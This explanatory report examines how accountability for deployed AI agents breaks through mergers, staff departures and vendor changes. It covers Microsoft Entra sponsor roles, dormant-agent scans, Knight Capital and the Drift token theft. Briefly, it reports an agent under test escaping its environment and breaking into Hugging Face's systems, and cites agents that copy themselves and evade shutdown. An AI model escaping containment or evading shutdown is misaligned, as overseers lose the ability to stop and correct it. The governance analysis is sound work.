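# Keeping accountability for deployed AI agents through mergers, reorganisations and vendor changes

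## Who answers for an AI agent, and how a corporate change breaks the link

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and take actions in other systems without a person approving each one. Companies use agents to answer customers, process claims, write code and buy goods. Some agents run for months or years, and in that time staff may leave, supplier contracts may end, and the owners may sell the business. An agent with a paid-up account and working logins will keep running after everyone who set it up has gone.

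Accountability for an AI agent means that an outsider harmed by the agent can find a company that must answer for the harm, and that somebody inside that company can stop the agent and explain what it is for. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue that every agent needs an identifiable party who answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it. They compare this to the way a manager answers for a team.

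The agent cannot be that party. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that a human operator who misuses access may lose a job or a professional reputation, and knows this beforehand. An agent has no job or reputation to lose. Engineers can retrain it, restrict its tools or shut it down, but the people and institutions around it bear the consequences of its mistakes. Accountability therefore depends on the connection between the software and those people, which a corporate change can break even if the software stays the same.

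### What an agent holds, and who stands around it

Reid and colleagues divide an agent into a model and two layers of ordinary software. The model plans the next step. A "harness" turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, so the agent can plan, act, observe and try again. A "scaffold" connects the model to tools, data and memory. For questions of responsibility, it is more useful to look at the agent's instructions, the model it runs on, its credentials and whatever it has stored from earlier work. A credential is a key, token or certificate that lets an agent into a system.

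In an invented example, a retailer uses an AI purchasing agent to reorder stock for its shops. The purchasing department wrote the agent's instructions, which list the approved suppliers and let it spend up to $50,000 a week without asking anyone. The agent has separate credentials for opening the stock database, placing orders on a portal that the suppliers share, releasing payments from the retailer's bank account, and sending email from a company address. Its memory is a file of notes from a year of trading, which records, for instance, that one supplier's December deliveries arrive late.

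The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent for its own purposes. It is also the responsible company, the legal entity that answers for what the agent does. A second company runs the platform on which the agent operates, and a third developed the model. Both are vendors, meaning companies that supply the agent, its platform or its model to the deployer. The users are the shop managers who send the agent requests. One purchasing manager is the responsible person, the named human in the responsible company who decides whether the agent runs, changes or stops. The suppliers receive the agent's orders and expect payment, but they have no part in this arrangement.

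Buying an agent in this way is becoming normal. Reid and colleagues spoke with insurers, banks, online marketplaces and start-ups in mid-2026 and found specialist firms offering agents as a service, often with their own engineers working inside the customer's organisation to fit the agent to its systems. A deployer no longer needs its own technical staff, and may have nobody who knows how its agent works once the vendor's engineers have left.

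### Four links that can fail separately

Four links tie the purchasing agent to somebody who can answer for it: a company that others can sue or fine, a person with the power to stop it, control of its credentials, and records that explain why the company deployed it. Having one of these links does not guarantee having the others.

If the retailer runs out of money, the purchasing manager may still work there and have the approval memo, and the IT department may still be able to cancel all four credentials. Those three links hold, but a supplier with an unpaid invoice will collect little or nothing because the retailer cannot pay.

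Suppose instead that the retailer prospers, but the manager resigns and is not replaced. The company can pay its debts, IT can still cancel the credentials and the memo is on file, but nobody thinks checking the orders is their job. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten governance specialists at large companies, who repeatedly feared that agents would go on giving themselves tasks with no clear human owner to shut them off. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and their interviews record worries rather than incidents. Still, there can be little time to notice a problem. In July 2026 an agent under test at OpenAI escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben recounts that Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over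 several days, which no human had directed step by step.

Control of the credentials means the practical ability to cancel or change them. The manager may have every right to stop the agent but find that the payment key sits on the vendor's platform, in an account that a departed contractor opened. Elsayed and Jones report that agents in large companies usually run with the access rights of the employee who created them, which ties a company's agent to one person's account. Even when the credentials work, they may not settle who is accountable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that technical protocols can show that an agent exists and that some system authorised it, but cannot establish who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted that authority. Blycha and colleagues are promoting a registration system of their own design, but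 the gap they describe is real whether or not one wants that system.

The loss of records is harder to notice. Suppose a new manager takes over with all the credentials and notices that the agent never buys from the cheapest supplier of children's pyjamas. The reason might be a safety recall, a lawsuit or a mistake in last year's instructions. Without a record of the reason, she can stop the agent but has no basis for deciding whether she should, and she cannot defend what it did if a supplier complains. In Elsayed and Jones's survey of 370 executives, 76.1 per cent rated transparent audit trails as critical or highly critical. Such a trail would list every order, but not the retailer's reason for setting the limit at $50,000.

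The other three links are how a company turns liability into controls before the agent acts and evidence that it keeps afterwards. Without those controls and that evidence, liability matters only after the harm is done. One could object that only the first link matters, since nobody asks whether an autopilot or a medical device is accountable; the law holds a company liable and leaves it to sort out its own affairs. DeBardeleben accepts that liability gives an organisation a reason to prevent harm, but the organisation still has to act on that reason.

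### Two cases in which everyone was still in place

In the cases courts have dealt with so far, the company behind the automated system had not been sold, merged or wound up. The results are fairly reassuring about the first link.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a traveller could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its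 own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

This was a small claim, the decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information and made no purchases. Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff but never produced them, so that defence failed. It also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure. Air Canada was solvent and still had its staff, yet missing documents weakened its case. A company that had bought its website the year before would probably have done no better.

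The American case concerns a vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using screening software from Workday, a supplier of personnel systems, and was rejected every time. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Workday asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the discrimination statutes do not cover software vendors. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main federal claims proceed (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2024).

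Lin relied on the older legal sense of "agent", someone who acts on another's behalf. The statutes define an employer to include any agent of the employer, so a company that takes over one of an employer's traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants, may be liable as an employer too. Lin found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating to software from delegating to a human, so liability depends on the function delegated. At the hearing, she had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly supplies a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, to employers who have no idea it does so. The lawyer conceded that a claim of intentional discrimination against the employers would require their knowledge, so it appeared that nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be. Lin rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment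 agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers.

That ruling tested only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim, and the case has moved slowly since. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) the same court gave preliminary certification to a group of age claims, a first step with a low bar, according to the law firm DWT (2025). An order of March 2026 let the applicants' age claims proceed and trimmed some others. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing summed it up as "not much, carry on" (Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law even for applicants elsewhere, because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Workday calls the claims false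 and denies that its tools make hiring decisions.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and not to certify wider classes. Workday argued that two different companies built the three disputed features and that each customer switches them on and configures them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. But the dispute is already partly about which of several companies did what, and a sale of any of them would make that harder to establish.

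### The corporate changes

Some changes leave the responsible company in existence. A reorganisation moves people, budgets and systems around inside the company, and may eliminate the team of the retailer's purchasing manager. In a share sale, the buyer acquires the company itself, which keeps its debts and contracts. The agent's orders still bind the same legal entity, though new owners often bring new managers and new IT. In a vendor replacement, the deployer replaces the supplier of the agent, its platform or its model. The old supplier may still have keys and logs on its servers when the contract ends.

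Other changes transfer the business to a different legal entity. In a statutory merger (one carried out under company law), the surviving company automatically takes over all assets and liabilities by law. The agent's credentials and contracts may then name a company that no longer exists. In an asset sale, the buyer takes selected property and contracts and generally leaves the seller's other liabilities behind, so the agent can go to the buyer while the debts from its past orders stay with the seller. In a spin-off, a parent company puts one of its businesses into a new company and distributes the new company's shares to its own shareholders. An agreement divides the assets and debts between the two, and the new company often keeps using the parent's systems for a time.

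When a company dissolves or goes bankrupt, there can be nobody left to pay a claim. Dissolution ends a company's legal existence, usually after it has settled what debts it can and distributed whatever remains. Statutes commonly allow late claims for a limited period, after which a claimant has no company to sue. In bankruptcy, a court oversees either a rescue plan for a company that cannot pay its debts or a sale of its assets. The company still exists in the meantime, but creditors generally have to halt their lawsuits and may recover only part of their money.

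| Change | Company to sue or fine | Person who can stop the agent | Control of credentials | Records of why it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganisation | holds | strained | depends | strained |
| Share sale | holds | strained | depends | depends |
| Statutory merger | holds | strained | strained | strained |
| Asset sale | strained | strained | strained | strained |
| Spin-off | strained | strained | strained | strained |
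| Dissolution | strained | strained | strained | strained |
| Bankruptcy | strained | strained | depends | depends |
| Vendor replacement | holds | holds | strained | strained |

These marks are judgements based on the definitions, and a well-run deal can do better than its row suggests. The first column, which is the main concern of merger law, holds in half of the cases, and the second holds in only one.

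### Agents that outlast their principal

An orphaned agent is one that can still act although no current person or company has accepted responsibility for it. Reid and colleagues discuss a related problem near the end of their report, when they consider whether the law should ever treat agents as persons. They write that current legal doctrine traces harm back to a principal, the party for whom the agent acts, who has obligations and whom a victim can pursue. This is difficult when there is no accountable principal, either because somebody set the agent up to act on its own behalf or because it "outlives or is detached from its human principal". They leave the question to legal scholars and lawmakers. Elsewhere they discuss agents that copy themselves and evade shutdown, so that instances a company believes it has switched off keep running with nobody overseeing them. An agent that can do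 neither can still be orphaned if people forget about it.

An agent that has outlived its company needs a different remedy from one that is detached. After a reorganisation, the purchasing agent may be detached because the retailer still exists but nobody there knows the agent is running. On the reasoning in *Moffatt*, the retailer would probably still have to answer for it. After a dissolution, the agent has outlived its company. A bank or a platform vendor could still cut it off, but a supplier with an unpaid bill may have no one to sue.

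An asset sale can produce some of both. Suppose the retailer sells its shops, stock and brand to a competitor and begins to wind up. The contract lists the stock database and the account on the suppliers' portal but not the agent, which runs on the vendor's platform under a subscription that the purchasing department paid for a year in advance. The purchasing manager has taken redundancy. The agent reads the database, which now belongs to the buyer, finds that stock is low and orders $50,000 of goods with a payment credential that still draws on the seller's bank account.

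## When the responsible person leaves or the team is dissolved

The retailer's agent can end up with no one responsible for it even if the company stays whole and keeps the same owners. For example, the purchasing manager might move to a job in the property division.

When the manager responsible for an AI agent that orders stock moves to another job, little changes at first. The agent keeps running, and she still answers questions about it as a favour. Her successor takes over her staff and budget, but the job description doesn't mention the agent because HR wrote it before the agent existed.

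A year later she leaves the company and the IT department closes her account. The effect on the agent depends on whose access it uses. If it runs under her login, which Elsayed and Jones found to be usual in large companies, closing the account stops the agent. The shops run short, someone complains, and the retailer has to find a new responsible person or do without the agent. IT staff who foresee this disruption may leave the account open, in which case the agent keeps acting in the name of someone who no longer works there. The purchasing agent, however, has four credentials of its own, so closing her account does not affect it.

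After that, the checks fail one at a time. The platform's monthly order report and a supplier's question about an odd order both go to a mailbox that nobody opens. The former manager does not respond to the annual access review, which requires her to confirm that the agent still needs its payment key. A setting that someone chose years before determines whether the key is cancelled when she doesn't respond. The vendor's subscription renews on a company card without anyone having decided to keep the agent running.

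Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that organisations give control away "one delegation at a time". They want a named person responsible for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents carry out, much as banking regulators ask for named senior managers. They mainly address the companies that build the most advanced AI, but they put the same questions to hospitals and factories that use it. A name is of limited use once that person has left, so somebody also has to notice departures and record a replacement.

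### Kinds of orphaned agent

Companies that look for orphaned agents usually start with a blank owner field, and they miss most kinds that way. *Orphaned Agent Detection and Remediation*, part of a governance framework for American financial firms that use Microsoft's tools, lists five conditions:

- The agent has no assigned owner.
- Its owner or sponsor has left, or IT has disabled that person's account.
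- The employee who built it has left.
- Someone has deleted the software environment it belonged to.
- It has been inactive for longer than the firm allows.

Microsoft's own "ownerless agents" display covers only the first. An agent with a former employee's name in the owner field still appears to have an owner, as the retailer's purchasing agent would. The framework has a separate category for "shadow agents", which were never on the firm's agent registry, so the firm has no record to show that an owner has left.

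Inactivity is a warning sign that an agent may be orphaned, but it isn't proof. An agent that prepares the annual accounts may sit idle for eleven months even though its owner is attentive, and an agent that nobody owns may place orders every day.

The framework also gives firms seven days to deal with an ownerless agent in its highest-risk tier, three days if the owner of the agent's environment has left, and thirty if the agent is only inactive. Under the framework, firms using Microsoft's government clouds, where the automatic tools may be missing, should compare the agent registry every quarter with HR's list of recent leavers and the list of disabled accounts. Any company with those three lists can make the same comparison, whatever software it uses.

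### Sponsors, owners and managers in Microsoft Entra

The main documented remedy is Microsoft Entra Agent ID. Entra is the directory where many companies keep staff accounts and control who can log in to what. Agent ID gives each agent an account, called an agent identity, and links people to it. Administrators create these identities from a template called a blueprint.

Microsoft separates technical administration from accountability for what the agent is for, and defines three roles.

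| Role | Who may hold it | What they may do | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor (required) | People, including guests from outside the company, and some kinds of group | Disable the agent, delete it in a way that others can reverse, change its sponsors, request access for it | Cannot change settings or credentials, or switch a disabled agent back on |
| Owner (optional) | People and software accounts, but not groups | Change settings and credentials, add owners and sponsors, disable, delete, re-enable and restore the agent | Powers cover only the agents assigned to them |
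| Manager (optional) | Individual people | Request access for the agent's user account and see the agent listed as reporting to them | Cannot change or delete the agent |

An agent's manager in Entra is easy to confuse with the sponsor's line manager, who matters more when somebody leaves. The agent's manager is above the agent on the organisation chart but has very little power over it.

Until September 2026, Microsoft's documentation also said that sponsors could enable agents. The change record *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* shows that Microsoft removed that statement on 4 September and added a warning that a sponsor who disables an agent by mistake must ask an owner or administrator to recover it.

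Entra splits the responsible person's job between sponsors and owners. A sponsor can stop the agent, but only an owner or an administrator can change or restart it. Owners are optional, so a sponsor may have no technical colleague to turn to except the central IT administrators.

The wrong person can also become the sponsor when an agent is created. If the person creating the agent names no sponsor, Entra generally makes that person the sponsor, although it exempts administrators to avoid overburdening them. If a contractor with a guest account had set up the purchasing agent, the contractor could have become its sponsor, leaving the purchasing manager with no formal role. HR might never have recorded the contractor's departure.

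### How sponsorship passes to the sponsor's line manager

When a sponsor leaves, Microsoft intends the sponsorship to go to the sponsor's line manager. Its documentation gives two accounts of how this happens.

Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* describes an automatic transfer of responsibility when the responsible person leaves, so that an agent always has an accountable human. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* adds that agents pass silently to that person's manager even if the company has not set up a workflow (an automated routine for staff changes). Neither document explains what in the system performs the transfer.

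The other account, in Microsoft's technical reference *Lifecycle Workflow built-in tasks* (copy from 20 August 2026), describes a task called "Transfer agent identity sponsorships to manager". The task finds every agent that the departing employee sponsors, adds the employee's manager as a sponsor and removes the employee. Its only stated prerequisite is that the manager field in the employee's directory record is filled in.

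An administrator has to put that task into a workflow by choosing a template for people who move or leave, setting what triggers it and which employees it covers, and selecting the sponsorship tasks. Microsoft also supplies a ready-made template for departing sponsors, which runs on the employee's recorded leaving date, emails the line manager and any co-sponsors, and transfers the sponsorships. A second template covers sponsors who change roles. Both templates require a licence for Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents.

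The technical reference is the better guide because it describes how the transfer works and under what conditions. A company would also have little use for a transfer task if the transfer happened anyway. Simform, a consultancy that sells agent projects built on Microsoft's cloud, noticed the same conflict and came to the same view. It adds that Microsoft documents no fallback for an employee whose manager field is blank. Based on the documentation from August and September 2026, a company should assume that sponsorship moves only if an administrator has built the workflow and the manager field is filled in. It can check by making a test account the sponsor of an agent and then taking the account through the normal leaving process.

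### When the whole department goes

Suppose the purchasing manager is the agent's sponsor and reports to a head of purchasing, who reports to the chief operating officer. The retailer has built the workflow and filled in every manager field. It then closes the purchasing department, and the purchasing manager and the head of purchasing leave on the same day.

The task moves sponsorship up one level, so when the purchasing manager and the head of purchasing both leave, the result depends on whose workflow runs first. If it runs first for the purchasing manager, her agent goes to the head of purchasing and then, when the workflow runs for him, to the chief operating officer. This order works well. If it runs first for the head of purchasing, he has no agent to move yet, and the later run for the purchasing manager assigns her agent to him after he has left. Microsoft's description of the task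 includes no step to check that the new sponsor still works for the company.

If the department shrinks over several months, the transfer may not happen. In Simform's example, a finance manager builds an agent in March, her department head leaves in June, so her manager field goes blank, and she resigns in September. The agent keeps running with a former employee as its accountable person.

A group can act as sponsor, but it can lose all its members at once. According to Microsoft (2026), new sponsor groups have had to be either Microsoft 365 groups or dynamic groups since May 2026. Entra selects the members of a dynamic group by a rule. If the rule selects everyone in the purchasing department, closing the department empties the group, and the agent still has a sponsor in the directory but no person responsible for it. Entra allows up to 100 sponsors for each agent, but adding more people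 from the same department doesn't help if the whole department closes. The retailer would do better with a second sponsor in finance, who has a reason to watch the spending and is unlikely to leave on the same day.

### When the new sponsor does not know what the agent does

Suppose the transfer works and the chief operating officer inherits the agent, which he has never heard of. Without the workflow, nobody would tell him that he is now responsible for it, even if Microsoft's more optimistic account is right.

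With the workflow, the chief operating officer gets an email, which may not help him much. In Microsoft's sample text, the recipient learns that a colleague has moved and that "you have taken over their agent ID sponsorships". Microsoft suggests adding details about employees and managers, such as names, job titles and leaving dates. If the company uses the sample unchanged, he will not learn from it that the agent buys stock, that it can spend $50,000 a week or that it holds a key to the bank account.

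The executive can leave the agent running, but it will keep buying under instructions he has not read. If he disables it and the shops then run out of stock, he must find an owner or an administrator to switch it back on. A busy executive will probably leave it running, since nothing has visibly gone wrong.

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to make a difference. They add that these people need information, independence and time as well as authority. By that standard, the transfer has given the chief operating officer authority but little else. The missing information is what the purchasing manager knew, or what she wrote in the approval memo if there was one, and Entra can transfer her sponsorship without passing on any of it.

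Regular reviews might catch this. In May 2026 Microsoft told customers that companies could ask sponsors to confirm that their agents were still needed, but that this was manual work for the time being (Microsoft, 2026). *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a tracker of changes to the company's documentation, shows that by early November the documentation described policies, still in preview, that require periodic reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors, with grace periods and penalties for agents that fail. Unlike a notice of transfer, reconfirmation requires sponsors to respond, but they may still click "yes" without knowing what they are confirming.

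A second preview policy notifies an agent's owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. Bradley (2026), in *Microsoft offers free clean-up for inactive Agent IDs*, notes that the policy is free and can exclude seasonal agents, but a company has to turn it on. An agent may have no owner to receive the first warning, so the administrator should also name fallback recipients. The policy would not catch the retailer's agent, which places orders every week and so will never count as inactive. An expiry date that also applied to active agents would catch it.

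Entra can also control only the agents and logins registered with it. Simform reports that Entra identities have been mandatory since July 2026 for new agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, while older agents can keep an earlier type of account. Microsoft began automatically moving some of these older agents to Entra identities in September. The purchasing agent runs on another vendor's platform and may have no Entra identity. Even if it had one, disabling that identity would not cancel a payment key issued by the bank. Someone at the retailer who knows that the key exists would have to ask the bank to cancel it.

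### What a scan of dormant agents measured

Most figures on forgotten agents come from companies that sell tools for finding or governing them. In October, *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the results of a twelve-week scan by Arrakis Security, a security vendor, which covered thousands of agents in its customers' live systems. About 76 per cent of the agents that were switched on had not run in the previous 60 days, and 44 per cent had not run in 180.

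These agents could still act. Someone outside the company could start about a quarter of the dormant ones by sending a message to the right web address, because those agents had no way to check who had sent it. If "dormant" means idle for 60 days, this is roughly one in five of all the agents that were switched on. Of all the agents examined, 19 per cent had keys or tokens written directly into their configuration that never expired and would not be affected by closing a leaver's account.

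However, the scan measured use, which does not show whether an agent has an owner. Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, said that nobody removes an unused agent "because in most companies nobody owns it". He may well be right, but the date an agent last ran cannot confirm his explanation. Some of the idle agents were presumably quarterly jobs with a conscientious owner, and others may have been abandoned drafts that never did any work. The scan would also have missed the retailer's problem, because it counts an orphaned agent that runs every day as healthy.

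The percentages should not be applied to companies in general, because companies that hire a firm to inspect their agents may be more worried or more careful than most. Arrakis also profits if the problem looks large. Its figures are good evidence that switched-on, unused agents with working access are common among its customers, but they do not measure how many agents have lost their responsible person. Estimating that would require matching the named owners and sponsors of many companies' agents against staff records, then asking the people who remain whether they know what they own. Credo AI's survey and interviews record worries, so they do not provide an estimate either.

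### Knight Capital, 2012

The best-documented case of a forgotten automated function starting to act again predates AI agents. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American stockbroker that accounted for about ten per cent of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after an error that lasted about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

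The program at fault was a conventional order router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares already traded and stopped sending orders when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counting step to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would have kept sending orders after the customer's order was complete, but this did no harm as long as nothing started it.

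In July 2012 Knight prepared to join a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, or yes-or-no order setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

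When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag started Power Peg, which sent orders without stopping. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning.

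Between about 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 emails that warned of the problem, identifying the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Their situation was much like that of the reports on the retailer's agent, except that the people who received the emails still worked at the company.

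The staff who tried to stop the router made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, which started Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The account where the unexplained shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Earlier compliance reviews had never covered unused code on the servers. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the new code's installation could have prevented the episode.

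Knight paid $12 million in the first case that the regulator brought under its market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). The company was therefore still there to answer for what its software did. But its staff did not know enough about an old function, Power Peg, and could not stop it in time. The SEC's order does not identify who had been responsible for Power Peg or whether that person had left, so the case is not evidence about staff departures. It does show that an unused function can be dangerous. Power Peg had been idle for nine years while Knight changed the software around it, and an instruction with a new meaning activated it.

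The purchasing agent could start ordering again in a similar way. Suppose the retailer moves its ordering to a new system but leaves the agent switched on, reading a database that nobody updates. Two years later, an engineer clears that database to reuse it for a test. The agent finds no stock recorded for any shop and begins to order. The $50,000 weekly limit would keep the loss far below Knight's if the bank or the payment system enforces it. If the limit exists only in the agent's instructions, the retailer is relying on the agent to follow them.

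## When a vendor is sold, fails or is replaced

The retailer's purchasing agent runs on a vendor's platform, and the vendor stores the credentials the agent uses. If the retailer cancels its subscription, it loses its login to the platform, but each credential keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it at the service that issued it.

### Why a token outlives the contract

Many of these credentials are OAuth tokens, which use a common standard for giving one online service access to another without sharing a password. When the purchasing manager first connected the agent to the company's email, the platform sent her to the email provider's login page. She logged in, saw a list of the permissions the platform requested, and clicked "allow". The email provider then issued two tokens to the platform.

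The access token goes with every request the agent makes, such as a message to a supplier, and usually expires within hours or days. The refresh token lasts much longer, often until someone revokes it. When the access token expires, the platform sends the refresh token to the email provider and gets a new access token. The manager never has to log in again, so the agent's access can continue for years after she has forgotten about it.

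The subscription is a contract between the retailer and the vendor, so the email provider is not notified when it ends. The provider will keep issuing access tokens to the vendor's software as long as the refresh token is valid.

Some services use an API key instead, a long string of characters that the customer creates in one service and pastes into another. The agent uses one to access the suppliers' portal. These keys often have no expiry date, and SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) notes that they may go unchanged for months. It adds that anyone who steals a live token or key skips the password and any second login check, because the login has already happened.

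In *The Salesloft incident*, the identity company Okta recommends tying each token to one machine, so that a stolen copy would be useless. This is a good defence against theft, but it doesn't stop a former vendor from using its token after the contract ends, because the vendor still has the right machine. Someone still has to review the permissions and cancel the old ones, but the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, found that companies tend to treat OAuth permissions as "set it and forget it".

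### Drift and its successive owners

Drift is an AI chat agent that answers visitors on company websites and passes promising ones to the sales staff. To do this, it needs access to the company's sales records, which are usually in Salesforce, a widely used customer database. Companies could also connect it to email, messaging and cloud storage.

Drift began as an independent company. Vista, a private equity firm, bought it in 2021, according to Breakout (2026), which sells a competing product. Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, acquired it in 2024. Forrester's *What Salesloft’s Acquisition Of Drift Means* describes the purchase as a way to add live chat to tools that had focused on email and phone. In August 2025 Salesloft announced a merger with Clari, a competitor.

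That merger had closed by 3 December 2025, when *Salesloft + Clari Merger* (BrynjaHill, 2025), a set of answers on Salesloft's community site, told customers that their contracts, prices and connections to other systems would not change. It also said that Drift remained "a key part" of the combined company and that improving it was a priority. On 6 March 2026, according to 1mind (2026), the combined company announced that it would gradually retire Drift. The announcement by Clari + Salesloft gave no final date for the product, but said that the company would refer existing Drift customers to 1mind, the AI sales company named as Drift's successor.

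A customer that connected Drift to its sales records in 2020 was trusting a small independent company. That permission could have stayed in force under Vista and then Salesloft without anyone at the customer approving it again. A customer that accepts the referral to 1mind, however, takes on a new vendor and has to grant it separate access. Clari + Salesloft keeps the old access tokens until someone revokes them.

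Companies can also gain access to a customer's data without becoming its vendor. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, its page of security notices, lists three subprocessors (firms that handle customers' data on the vendor's behalf) added to services including Drift in the first half of 2026. 1mind became one of them on 30 May. It could therefore handle a Drift customer's data under the old contract even if that customer had turned down the referral.

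### The theft of Drift's tokens in 2025

In 2025 an intruder stole the tokens that Drift held for its customers. Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, which dated the start of the intrusion to 22 March. Between March and June the intruder used Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-hosting service, to download code, add a guest user and set up automated routines. According to Clari/Salesloft's summary of the investigation, the intruder also searched for secrets such as passwords and keys, and took some.

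The intruder then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connected systems. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reported in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder first got into the GitHub account, or why the tokens were stored where they were. According to SpecterOps's account, AWS keys were in the code, which would explain how the intruder got from GitHub into AWS, but its author says he filled gaps in the public record with informed speculation.

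From 8 to 18 August the intruder used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce databases. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, the first full public account, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) judged that the main aim was to find more credentials. The intruder searched the stolen records for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support tickets were a likely source because customers sometimes paste passwords into them when asking for help. On 9 August the intruder also read email in a very small number of Google accounts connected to Drift.

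Larsen later told The Record that Google knew of at least 700 victims (*Salesloft*). They included the security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, as well as Workday, the personnel software supplier in the *Mobley* case. Workday disconnected Drift on 23 August after being told of the theft, according to the tracker *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*.

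It took more than two weeks to shut off the access, because no single company could cancel everything.

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they cancelled or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft, with Salesforce | All tokens connecting Drift to Salesforce |
| 28 August | Google | Stolen tokens for Drift's email feature, and the link between Drift and Google's office software |
| 28 August | Salesforce | Drift's connections to Salesforce and to two of its other products, Slack and Pardot |
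| By 5 September | Salesloft | The central keys behind Drift's OAuth connections, which invalidated all affected tokens |
| From late August | Each customer | API keys it had created for Drift in other services |

The first cancellation of tokens came two days after the theft from Salesforce ended. The email tokens remained valid for 19 days after the intruder used them, partly because the early warnings were too narrow. In its notice of 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not say that anyone had stolen tokens, as Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out. It then said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August Larsen and colleagues advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

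The last row of the table matters most for an agent like the retailer's. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but it could not cancel an API key that a customer had created at another company. It told customers to look up their connections in Drift's settings and revoke each key at the service that had issued it. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September, and customers could not open those settings until it came back on 16 September. A customer that had kept its own list of keys could still revoke them during the outage.

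No one has published a finding that the acquisition caused the breach. It is reasonable to suspect that it contributed, because the attacker went from Salesloft's GitHub account to Drift's cloud systems, a route that might not have existed if the two companies had stayed separate. Breakout, which wants Drift's customers, goes further and blames Vista for neglecting the product. Mandiant's published summary doesn't mention the 2024 purchase or any mistake in combining the companies.

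### Whether former customers were exposed

The best evidence that Drift tokens stayed in place after contracts ended comes from SpyCloud, a company that tracks stolen credentials. SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident* says the company "was previously a customer of Salesloft & Drift", but when it learned of the theft, it still had to cancel a token that connected Drift to its Salesforce database. It then searched its other systems for connections to either product and switched them off.

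SpyCloud does not say when its contract ended. If it left years before the theft, its former vendor had held a working token all that time with no business reason to do so. The case is much weaker if SpyCloud left only a few weeks before the theft, or dropped Drift because of it. SpyCloud is also only one company, and neither Google nor Salesloft has published how many of the 700 or more victims were former customers. At least one token probably still worked after its contract ended, but this case does not show how common that was.

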